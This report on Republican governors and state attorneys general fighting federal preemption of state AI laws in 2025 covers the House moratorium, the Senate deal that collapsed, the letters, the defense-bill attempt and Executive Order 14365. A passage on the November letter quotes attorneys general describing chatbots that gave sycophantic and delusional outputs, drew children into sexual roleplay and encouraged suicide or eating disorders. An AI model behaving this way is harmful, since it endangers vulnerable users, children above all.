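# Republican governors and state attorneys general against federal preemption of AI laws, 2025 to 2026

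## Federal preemption and the ten-year moratorium proposed in May 2025

States have passed most of the AI legislation in the United States. In *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws*, MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 99 AI-related laws passed by states in 2024 and another 61 by the middle of May 2025. Congress had passed no general AI statute. Since that May, Republican leaders in Congress and the Trump administration have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI, and many Republican governors and state attorneys general have fought them, often alongside Democrats. The first attempt, a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, passed the House as part of a budget bill and failed in the Senate on 1 July 2025. Later attempts used the annual defense bill and, in December 2025, an executive order.

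### How federal law displaces state law

Federal preemption comes from Article VI of the Constitution, whose Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a state law gives way where it conflicts with a valid federal one. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, distinguishes preemption that Congress writes into a statute from preemption that judges infer. Judges infer it where federal rules cover a field so completely that they leave states no room, where nobody could obey both laws, or where the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Because there was so little federal AI law from which judges could infer preemption, the 2025 dispute was mostly about wording that would preempt state laws expressly.

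Congress can preempt state law broadly or narrowly. It could, for example, displace all or only part of a hypothetical state law that requires companion chatbots to remind users every hour that they are talking to a machine and lets the state attorney general seek $5,000 for each violation.

- Under a full federal standard, Congress writes one rule for the whole country, say a single notice at the start of each conversation, and forbids states to ask for more. The hourly reminder is dead. Users still get the single notice.
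- Under floor preemption, the single notice is only a minimum. The hourly reminder survives because it is stricter, while a neighboring state's weaker rule, under which a chatbot need only answer truthfully when someone asks, gives way. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law group, gives the Clean Water Act as an example: states may set tighter pollution limits than the federal ones but not looser ones.
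- Under a moratorium, Congress writes no chatbot rule at all. The hourly reminder stays on the books, but for ten years the attorney general cannot enforce it, and a company can ignore it. Users may get no notice of any kind.

A moratorium is legally a kind of preemption, since a federal law overrides the state's power to enforce, and both sides in 2025 used the two terms loosely. The practical difference is that a moratorium pauses state authority without requiring any federal standard in its place, as Alvarez (2025) stressed in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

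### What governors and attorneys general stood to lose

Preemption limits governors and state attorneys general in different ways. A governor signs or vetoes the bills a legislature passes. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, enforces its consumer protection laws and can sue companies and the federal government.

The moratorium would have left governors free to sign AI bills but given them little reason to. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that states could still pass laws but were unlikely to adopt ones they could not enforce.

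Attorneys general stood to lose power more directly, though less of it than some opponents implied. They usually rely on general statutes against unfair and deceptive business practices, and the law firm Kelley Drye, in *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*, thought the House text was not meant to cover such statutes. An attorney general could presumably still have sued a company that lied about its chatbot, but would have lost the power to enforce duties written specifically for AI, such as disclosures and risk assessments. A full federal standard would impose a similar limit unless Congress lets the states enforce it, and attorneys general of both parties had already asked for that shared authority.

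Republican states stood to lose laws of this kind, the best known being Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security). Governor Bill Lee signed it on 21 March 2024 to protect the state's music industry, which has more than 61,000 jobs, according to the Tennessee Governor's Office's *Gov. Lee Signs ELVIS Act Into Law* (2024). State law already protected a person's name, image and likeness, and the act added the voice, real or simulated. Under the wording in Loeb & Loeb's *Tennessee Leads the Charge in Codifying Legislation to Combat AI Misuse* (2024), the act also allows civil suits against anyone who distributes software whose main purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission.

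Utah focused on disclosure in the three AI bills that Governor Spencer Cox signed in March 2025, two of which narrowed a 2024 act. According to Gluck's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025), a company that uses generative AI with a consumer must disclose it when the consumer clearly asks. People in licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked when the AI collects sensitive data and gives advice on matters like health or money. The third law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human before first use, after a week without use and on request, and it bars their suppliers from selling users' health information. The state's consumer protection division, with the attorney general's counsel, can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

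Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas signed an amendment to the state's publicity rights law on 26 February 2025. It bars commercial use of an AI-generated copy of someone's voice or likeness without that person's consent and lets the person sue (Akin, *Arkansas Protects Individuals Whose Voice or Likeness Are Replicated Through AI*, 2025). Montana, which also has a Republican governor, lets candidates sue over undisclosed deepfakes spread within 60 days of an election.

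Both sides understated the uncertainty about how many of these laws the moratorium would have blocked. It would clearly have blocked Utah's disclosure rules, because they apply only to AI and carry civil fines. But Cantwell wrote only that laws like Tennessee's "could be preempted".

### The House text

*US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) traces the idea to May 2024, when Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period" modeled on the 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet access. At a hearing in early May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a ten-year version. Altman was not sure what a learning period meant but liked the sound of "one federal approach focused on light touch".

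Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the text of the moratorium on 11 May 2025. Section 43201 of the committee's *Title IV—Energy and Commerce, Subtitle C—Communications* (2025) would have barred states, cities and counties, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It defined an automated decision system as any computational process, even one built on ordinary statistics, that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making", which would seem to include credit scoring.

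The exceptions protected laws whose main purpose was to remove obstacles to AI or streamline permits for it, laws that put no special requirement on AI beyond what comparable technology faced, and reasonable fees charged on equal terms. Because the list joined its items with "and", a strict reader could have concluded that a state law had to meet every condition at once. Few consumer protection laws would have qualified under that reading, since few have helping AI as their main purpose.

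The committee approved the bill 30–24 along party lines on 14 May (The Markup, 2025), and the full House passed it 215–214 on 22 May. By then, the drafters had limited the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most legislation needs 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats. However, the Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions from reconciliation bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental to their policy aim. So Section 43201 opened with $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued that the moratorium would "safeguard" that money,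 Inside Global Tech (2025) reported. Guthrie explained in a statement to a hearing on 21 May, printed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), that state rules might make the tools more expensive or keep companies from building them. This connection between the moratorium and the budget was weak, and the Senate spent June trying to strengthen it.

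### The Senate versions

- On 5 June Cruz's committee tied the moratorium to BEAD, the program of more than $42 billion that pays states to extend high-speed internet. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) described $500 million in new money for states that paused their AI rules, a change a committee aide put down to the Byrd rule. Alvarez reads the same draft as a ban that still bound every state, whether or not it took the money, and notes that the exemption for criminal laws had gone.
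- On 25 June the committee released a version that renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and tied it more closely to the broadband grants. The ten years stayed.
- On 27 June came another rewrite, after the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, reportedly told Cruz that the previous text might break it.
- On 29 June Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a leading Republican critic, announced a deal with Cruz to shorten the pause, Communications Daily (2025) reported. It would now last five years.

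The broadband dispute was over how much money a state would put at risk. Cruz said only the new $500 million. *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), from the Center for American Progress, concluded that the 25 June text could put the whole $42.45 billion at risk. The federal government had promised that money to the states but paid out little of it. The draft let the Commerce Department cancel the grant of a state that broke the pause, and made the pause a condition of any money the department awarded afterwards. The Center opposed the pause, but the wording supports its reading, and it conceded that the 27 June rewrite fixed nearly all the problems it had identified. Cantwell was still disputing the amount with Cruz on 30 June.

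The five-year version also exempted laws on children's online safety, deceptive practices, and a person's name and likeness. The last exemption addressed Tennessee's concern about the ELVIS Act. But CIO Dive quoted J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the exemptions meaningless because another clause blocked any state law that put an "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI. A state could have defended the hourly chatbot reminder as a child safety measure, but the company would have argued that requiring it every hour was an undue burden, and a judge would have had to decide. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

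### The case for preemption

Supporters argued first that complying with differing state laws was costly, especially for startups. A company that sells software nationally has to learn and obey every state's definitions, notices and audit rules, and a large firm can spread that expense in a way a startup cannot. Guthrie's statement to the 21 May hearing of the House Energy and Commerce Committee cited more than 1,000 AI bills introduced since January. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* collected statements making the same point from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the American Innovators Network, a startup lobby. The number of bills is a poor measure of the burden, since most bills die and MultiState had counted only 61 enactments by then. The worry about small firms is more convincing, because even a few dozen differing laws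 are a lot for a company with no lawyers.

The constitutional argument for preemption is that Congress has power over commerce between the states, and a chatbot trained in one state and used in all of them is a clear example of such commerce. "AI doesn't understand state borders," Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, said in an Associated Press story that MarketBeat carried.

Supporters also feared that California, which had passed more AI bills since 2016 than any other state, would end up setting the rules for the rest of the country. Thierer told the May hearing that American developers were caught between a "Brussels effect" and a "Sacramento effect". If a company finds it cheaper to build one product than fifty, it builds for the strictest large market, and California's rules then affect Texans, who had no vote in electing the people who wrote them. I think this argument is the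 most likely to persuade a Republican governor, because it uses states' rights to justify limiting state laws. The Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes, named Colorado as well as California and warned against regulating AI "to death".

Supporters of the moratorium also cited competition with China and national security. Guthrie told a Washington lunch on 24 June that "we have to beat China", Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium* (2025) reported, and Google called the moratorium a first step toward protecting national security. Sean Heather of the Chamber of Commerce told the May hearing that in 2024 private AI investment in the United States was twelve times China's, and that American developers produced 40 leading models to China's 15. That lead could also count against the need for a moratorium, since the country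 built it while states were free to legislate, although few of their AI laws had yet taken effect.

Most of this supports a national standard better than it supports the moratorium, which did not include one. Heather said that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves, but Europe prevents that with its own AI law, which Heather had criticized at length in the same testimony. Obernolte argued that Congress had to stop the states first in order to act at all, because state legislators grew attached to their own frameworks and then resisted a federal one, as they had with privacy law. "No one wants this to go on for ten years," Obernolte told the committee. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed that a patchwork was bad for business but expected Congress to feel less pressure to legislate if states could not regulate AI. Jared Polis, the Democratic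 governor of Colorado, who had signed one of the broadest state AI laws a year earlier, supported a moratorium but wanted it to last two to four years.

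## The letters against the moratorium, May to July 2025

### The attorneys general's letter of 16 May

Five days after Guthrie's text appeared, 40 attorneys general asked the leaders of both parties in Congress to drop it. They wrote through the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), the nonpartisan body that sends joint letters for attorneys general. Two Republicans, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and John Formella of New Hampshire, led the letter with two Democrats, Phil Weiser of Colorado and Charity Clark of Vermont, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025).

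They argued first that the moratorium would block too many state laws. In a passage that Senate Democrats reprinted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, they said it threatened "hundreds" of existing and pending laws from legislatures of both parties, some of them many years old. *Budget Bill's Ban on Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Draws States' Ire* (Adams, 2025), in the conservative Daily Signal, quoted their examples, which were laws on AI-generated explicit material, deepfakes that mislead voters or consumers, algorithms that set rents, spam calls and texts, disclosure when a consumer is dealing with an AI, and the use of people's identities in endorsements. The list included rents and spam because the House had defined automated decision systems so broadly that software recommending a rent would probably count.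 The example of explicit material became less persuasive within days, when the House exempted laws with criminal penalties, but regained its force in June, when Cruz's committee removed the exemption.

The attorneys general also complained that the bill put nothing in place of the state laws. In a passage quoted by StateScoop, they wrote that it was "irresponsible" to block all state action while Congress did nothing. This was their best argument, because it holds even if fifty sets of rules are a burden. Obernolte answered that Congress would act once the states had stopped. But Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, told The Texas Tribune (2025) that he was unsure Congress could write anything that would keep up with the technology. Skrmetti overreached when he said in a separate statement that the amendment "guarantees" repeated violations of privacy, consumer protection and antitrust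 laws. If Kelley Drye read the House text correctly, attorneys general would have kept their general consumer protection statutes.

The attorneys general accepted a federal role in regulating AI. They cited a bipartisan request from June 2023, in which attorneys general had asked for power to enforce any federal AI rules alongside federal agencies, and they offered to work with Congress along those lines. They also conceded that AI raised national security questions for the federal government to handle, and agreed that the United States had to lead the world in AI. A federal law with real duties and shared enforcement would have met most of their objections.

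The signers came from 37 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands. Fifteen were Republican state attorneys general, from Arkansas, Indiana, Kansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Hampshire, North Dakota, Ohio, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, South Dakota, Tennessee, Utah and Virginia. Every Democratic state attorney general signed, so the 13 who did not were all Republicans, including those of Texas, Florida and Georgia. Republican state attorneys general were split almost evenly, which is not clear from the word "bipartisan". Some of the 13 may have had too little time, because the text was so new.

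Other sources give different totals. State AG Report's *Bipartisan AGs* gives 37, which is correct for the states alone. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition* (2025) gives 39, which probably leaves out Illinois itself. The 49 in PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Group of State AGs Press Congress to Nix 10-Year Moratorium* (2025) does not match any way of counting the signatures.

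### The governors' letter of 27 June

Six weeks later, on 27 June 2025, seventeen Republican governors led by Sanders wrote to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson. Unlike the attorneys general, who had written to both parties, the governors wrote only to their own. They supported the budget bill and praised its tax cuts, welfare changes and border funding, but asked Thune and Johnson to remove the moratorium, which they called "one small portion" of the bill, before it reached Trump.

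The governors named laws from only two states. Arkansas had set basic copyright rules for generative AI, protected people's likenesses and banned sexually explicit AI images of real people, and Utah required disclosure. *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*, from the Arkansas Governor's Office, identifies the Arkansas laws as Acts 927, 159 and 977, all of which Sanders had signed that year. On China, the governors agreed that AI was the next front in industrial competition and pointed out that states had already barred companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party from buying farmland, but they would not give up their residents' safety to win.

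On federalism, they argued that states should be "laboratories of democracy", and that burying such a provision in a budget bill without public debate was the opposite of what the Founders intended. This is weak as constitutional law, since the Founders also wrote the Supremacy Clause, but it was a fair complaint about procedure. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the House bill and later admitted she had not known the moratorium was in it.

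The governors described a flat ten-year ban, which is what the House had passed. By then Cruz's committee was instead attaching a condition on state AI laws to broadband grants, which the governors did not mention. The omission is odd, because the money gave rural states one of their better arguments. Adams reported that critics of the Senate version noted that California, with a budget of about $327 billion, could give up its $1.9 billion in broadband money and keep its AI laws. A poorer state would have found that much harder, so the condition would have put the least pressure on California, whose laws drew the most complaints from Cruz's office.

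The table sorts the 27 Republican governors then in office by whether they signed in June and whether their state's attorney general had signed in May.

| | Attorney general signed | Attorney general did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Governor signed** | Arkansas (Sanders), Louisiana (Landry), North Dakota (Armstrong), Oklahoma (Stitt), South Carolina (McMaster), South Dakota (Rhoden), Tennessee (Lee), Utah (Cox) | Alabama (Ivey), Alaska (Dunleavy), Georgia (Kemp), Idaho (Little), Iowa (Reynolds), Missouri (Kehoe), Montana (Gianforte), Nebraska (Pillen), Wyoming (Gordon) |
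| **Governor did not sign** | Indiana (Braun), Mississippi (Reeves), Nevada (Lombardo), New Hampshire (Ayotte), Ohio (DeWine), Vermont (Scott), Virginia (Youngkin) | Florida (DeSantis), Texas (Abbott), West Virginia (Morrisey) |

Kentucky, which has a Democratic governor and a Republican attorney general, is the only other state with no signatory on either letter against the moratorium.

Greg Abbott had just signed a broad Texas AI law, so his absence is not evidence that he favored the moratorium. The Texas Tribune said the law would probably put the state's share of the new federal AI money at risk. Cornyn was worried about the same law, and Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, called the moratorium "federal overreach".

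Ron DeSantis does not appear to have taken a public position on the moratorium between May and July 2025, though he may have made remarks that drew no coverage. The opposition he is now known for came later. In December 2025, he wrote that a ten-year moratorium would stop Florida from protecting children and families, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal*.

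### Sanders's case

Sanders, who was Trump's press secretary in his first term, published *America Can't Wait 10 Years to Regulate AI* in The Washington Post the same week as the governors' letter. The op-ed shares whole paragraphs with the letter but is blunter about Congress. Sanders wrote that lawmakers had moved at a "glacial" pace to protect children on social media and that industry lobbying would paralyze them again on AI. Meanwhile, she warned, Arkansas and other states would be unable to outlaw AI-generated child pornography for ten years. She repeated the point to the Daily Signal, as Adams (2025) reported on 26 June in *Sarah Sanders Joins Conservative Critics of AI Provision in GOP Budget Bill*.

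Cruz's spokeswoman, Macarena Martinez, disputed this. She told Adams that the provision did not affect a state's "generally applicable" laws on privacy, children's online safety or child sexual abuse material, and asked whether senators wanted their constituents to live under the mandates of California and Colorado. But Act 977 had extended Arkansas's existing law on abuse material specifically to AI-generated images, and it was unclear whether that extension counted as generally applicable. Sanders's legal concern was legitimate, but she presented it as a certainty. She also left out that under the Senate's approach a state might keep enforcing its law but lose money. And she did not mention that in May Trump had signed a bill, steered through Congress by Cruz, that made it a federal crime to share explicit images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images.

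Sanders's op-ed, unlike the governors' letter, listed Illinois, a Democratic state, beside Tennessee and Utah as a place with sensible AI rules. In both texts she said that Congress had added the provision, which let her oppose it without opposing Trump. She kept to that position after the vote. In *Following Calls from Sanders, AI Regulatory Moratorium Removed*, from the Arkansas Governor's Office, she called the removal a "monumental win" for state leaders and for Trump's bill. She also thanked Blackburn by name. Yet Cruz had just told the Senate that Trump thought the compromise with Blackburn was "a terrific agreement".

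### How the compromise collapsed

Blackburn said she accepted the five-year version on 29 June because Cruz had agreed to exempt state laws that protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals" (Axios, *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal*, 2025). She may have had a second reason. *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, cites a Politico report that she hoped Cruz would help advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

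That night the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, concluded that the exemptions probably did not work. The draft listed kinds of state law that would survive, ending with common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. This was followed by a comma and a condition about "undue or disproportionate" burdens. If the condition applied only to common law, Tennessee's ELVIS Act was safe. But in a passage reprinted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, the institute read the comma as applying the condition to everything on the list. The ELVIS Act would struggle to meet that condition because it deliberately targets voice cloning, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies.

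By Monday a coalition of more than 130 organizations was making the same objection, and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and Songwriters of North America had come out against the deal. Parents had already been pressing senators. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing a chatbot company over her son's suicide, had written the week before that a moratorium would give AI companies a license to sell dangerous products (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Associated Press).

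The populist right joined the opposition. According to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Mike Davis, a lawyer close to Trump's circle, persuaded former Trump aide Steve Bannon on Monday morning to oppose the deal on his show. Bannon then phoned Blackburn and promised his audience's support if she withdrew from the deal. At about 8 p.m. she announced that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", and an hour later she and Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the whole provision.

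An amendment fails on a tie, so four Republicans had to join the 47 Democrats to strike the moratorium. Nguyen counts Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky as the first three, which left the count at 50–50 until Susan Collins of Maine joined them. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had also opposed the moratorium, according to The Texas Tribune, so the amendment may have had a majority before Collins joined. Supporters of the moratorium waited through the night for a statement from Trump that never came. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the provision. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the whole budget bill, cast the only vote against.

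Cruz voted to remove his own provision, which he said could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to the deal. Nobody in Nguyen's account seems to have doubted that on Monday morning. Once the amendment was sure to pass, Republicans had little reason to go on record for an unpopular provision that Trump had not publicly defended, so the vote does not show that 99 senators opposed a moratorium.

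### How far the letters explain the vote

Neither letter had a visible effect on the next decision. The House passed the moratorium six days after the attorneys general wrote. Blackburn made her deal with Cruz two days after the governors wrote, although Bill Lee, her own state's governor, was among them. Republican senators had also opposed the provision before the governors' letter. Blackburn had written to Thune against it on 25 June, and Hawley had signed her letter. Her withdrawal from the deal on 30 June decided the matter, but she had been ready to vote for a five-year pause after both letters had been sent.

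It is uncertain how much Bannon influenced that withdrawal. Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people had contacted Senate offices 9,000 times, and Republican staffers credited Bannon and Davis, but Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. She publicly objected to the wording, which is more consistent with the influence of the institute's analysis than with that of Bannon's talk show.

The Senate parliamentarian cleared the provision under the Byrd rule on the day the governors wrote, provided its conditions applied only to the $500 million in new money, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill*. But the rule had already led Cruz to attach the moratorium to grants. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), this backfired because it let opponents warn about the rest of the broadband money. The budget process also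 let any senator force a vote on removing the provision. In the House, where the bill had passed by one vote, Greene was threatening to vote no if the bill came back with the moratorium in it.

The state officials mostly made it politically safer for Republican senators to oppose the moratorium. A senator who voted to strip the provision could point to 17 governors who supported the rest of the bill, and the Republican Governors Association publicized their letter. The American Civil Liberties Union also cited the letter against the compromise, and Senate Democrats listed the two letters first among their reasons to reject the moratorium. Republican state legislators added to the pressure. Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* reported that Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina state representative, told reporters he would pass AI rules "just to challenge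 it in court".

Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, probably came closest to influencing the outcome. He had joined Blackburn and Cantwell at an online roundtable on 18 June, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. On 26 June he wrote on X that the moratorium's broad definitions still put the ELVIS Act at risk. Four days later Blackburn abandoned the compromise because a new draft had much the same problem. There is no public proof that she was following his advice, but he had raised the objection before the compromise existed.

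Transformer thought a moratorium aimed only at safety rules for the most powerful models would probably have passed, since Blackburn had been willing to accept one that exempted laws protecting children and artists. That was a discouraging conclusion for people worried about catastrophic risks from AI. The letters give it some support, because the laws that the governors and attorneys general chose to defend were about explicit images, impersonation and disclosure. A new bill could exempt those laws and still block many others. On the Senate floor, Cruz blamed the defeat on China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups, and did not mention the Republican governors and attorneys general. Within days, Guthrie said he would look for another way to get preemption through Congress.

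## The defense bill and the executive order, November and December 2025

### The attempt to use the defense bill

Supporters of preemption next turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. On 17 November 2025 House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana told Punchbowl News that House Republican leaders wanted the bill to bar states from enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). The next evening Trump asked on Truth Social for "one Federal Standard" and told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". Supporters had waited in vain for a public statement from him in June.

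House leaders had probably not written a federal standard. After the attempt failed, Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported that it was still unclear what the text would have been. Opponents were arguing against the second moratorium they expected.

Sanders and DeSantis objected within days. DeSantis wrote, "Sneaking it into the defense bill is an insult to voters," and Sanders wrote, "Drop the preemption plan now and protect our kids and communities" (Nusca, 2025, *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation*). DeSantis was repeating the governors' June complaint about procedure. Sanders's position was more awkward than in June, when she had treated the moratorium as Congress's idea, because Trump had now publicly asked for one.

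A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked the same week, but Republican leaders reportedly urged Trump to hold it back while they tried to put preemption in the defense bill. The White House and its allies pressed for the provision through the Thanksgiving recess, according to *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that Scalise conceded on 2 December that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, though he was "still looking at other places". Senate Majority Leader John Thune told the Washington Examiner that the provision was "controversial" and that both sides were "kind of dug in". The final text, released on 7 December, left it out.

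It is hard to tell how much the Republican governors contributed to this defeat. A defense bill, unlike a budget bill, needs Democratic votes in the Senate, and most Democrats opposed preemption. Scalise said the defense bill needed a separate coalition.

### The attorneys general's letter of 25 November

A week before Scalise gave up, 36 attorneys general urged congressional leaders to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the defense bill, JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported. They again wrote through NAAG. Republicans Derek Brown of Utah and John Formella of New Hampshire led the letter with Democrats Letitia James of New York and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, according to NC Political News' *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban*.

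NAAG lists signers from 32 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands. (A separate NAAG (2025) page lists Nebraska instead of Nevada, but the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Back on Latest Attempt by Congress* (2025) confirms Nevada.) Eleven of the signers appear to be Republican state attorneys general, from Idaho, Indiana, Kansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Hampshire, Ohio, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Tennessee and Utah.

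That was four fewer Republicans than in May. Idaho had joined, but Arkansas, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia had dropped out. Trump's endorsement may have deterred some of them. Sanders was attacking the plan at the time, but her own attorney general did not sign. The only Democratic state attorney general who did not sign was Phil Weiser of Colorado, who had helped lead the May letter and now sent his own. Weiser argued in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress* that where states adopt bad laws, the answer is to improve them rather than stop every state from protecting consumers.

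Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* described the letter as a short follow-up to the one in May. The new letter listed much the same laws at risk, but chatbots were far more prominent. In a passage quoted by the Morristown Minute, the attorneys general wrote that "sycophantic and delusional generative AI outputs" had driven people into mental illness, suicide and violence. They also described chatbots that had engaged children in sexual roleplay, encouraged suicide and promoted eating disorders.

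Raúl Labrador of Idaho, the one new Republican, could point to a felony conviction under his state's ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse images, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Attorneys general in Washington and Idaho object to latest attempt to ban*. Examples like this persuade Republicans, but they also suggest an easy concession to supporters of preemption, who could promise to spare child safety laws and go after the rest. The White House did roughly that two weeks later.

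### What Trump ordered

On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, with Cruz standing beside him. The text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives these instructions to federal agencies:

- **Lawsuits.** The Attorney General has 30 days to set up a unit, the AI Litigation Task Force, that does nothing except fight state AI laws in court. Its lawyers can argue that a state has intruded on interstate commerce in breach of the Constitution, that federal rules already in force override the state's law, or that the law has some other legal defect.
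- **A list of "onerous" laws.** The Commerce Department has 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish it. The list must include laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The order leaves "onerous" undefined.
- **Broadband money.** By the same date, the department must make states with listed laws ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, meaning money for purposes other than building networks, as far as federal law allows.
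- **Other grants.** All agencies must review whether they can deny discretionary grants to states that enact conflicting laws. A state that already has such a law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts.
- **A disclosure standard.** Within 90 days of the list's publication, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must start considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
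- **A statement on deception.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.

Under Section 8 of the executive order, two White House advisers are to draft legislation for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws. One is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Their draft must not propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or how state governments buy and use AI. It can add other exceptions.

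The order names only one state law, Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. Bullock (2025) notes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, that the leaked draft had also criticized California's safety law for the most powerful models and had not mentioned children.

### DeSantis's reply

DeSantis had announced his own AI legislation a week earlier, on 4 December. Route Fifty's *'Age of darkness and deceit'* (2025) reported that he called a federal moratorium "overreach" and possibly unconstitutional. DeSantis was more careful on 8 December, when Trump said that an order was coming. He wrote on X that an executive order could not preempt state legislation, but "Congress could, theoretically". Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025) reported that he had also objected to Congress blocking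 the states without a "coherent regulatory scheme" of its own. His position seems to have been that Congress can preempt state AI laws but should not do so without setting federal rules in their place.

At a roundtable on 15 December, DeSantis repeated that preemption requires an act of Congress and said Florida's plans were "very consistent" with the order anyway, according to Fox Business' *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump's executive order*. Costeines reported in *DeSantis Moves Forward with AI Protection Plans Despite Executive Order* (2025) that he expected any lawsuits to be about California and Colorado doing "really crazy things".

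The table compares his claim with the proposals in *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (Florida Governor's Office, 2025). The middle column lists the exceptions in section 8, which limit only the draft legislation.

| Florida proposal | Exception in section 8 | Main exposure under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Parents can read a child's chatbot conversations, set hours and receive alerts | Child safety | Commerce list, then loss of grants |
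| Rules on deepfakes and explicit material | Child safety, for images of minors | Commerce list, mainly for images of adults |
| No DeepSeek or other Chinese AI tools in state and local government | Government procurement and use | Very little |
| Limits on data center subsidies, utility charges and sites | Data center infrastructure | A federal permitting law could override local bans |
| Companies must tell customers when they are talking to an AI | None | Commerce list, as a forced disclosure; perhaps the FCC standard |
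| Insurers cannot deny a claim on AI's decision alone, and regulators can inspect the model | None | Commerce list; perhaps the FCC standard |
| No AI "licensed" therapy; consent for use of a person's name or likeness; limits on selling personal data | None | Commerce list, then loss of grants |

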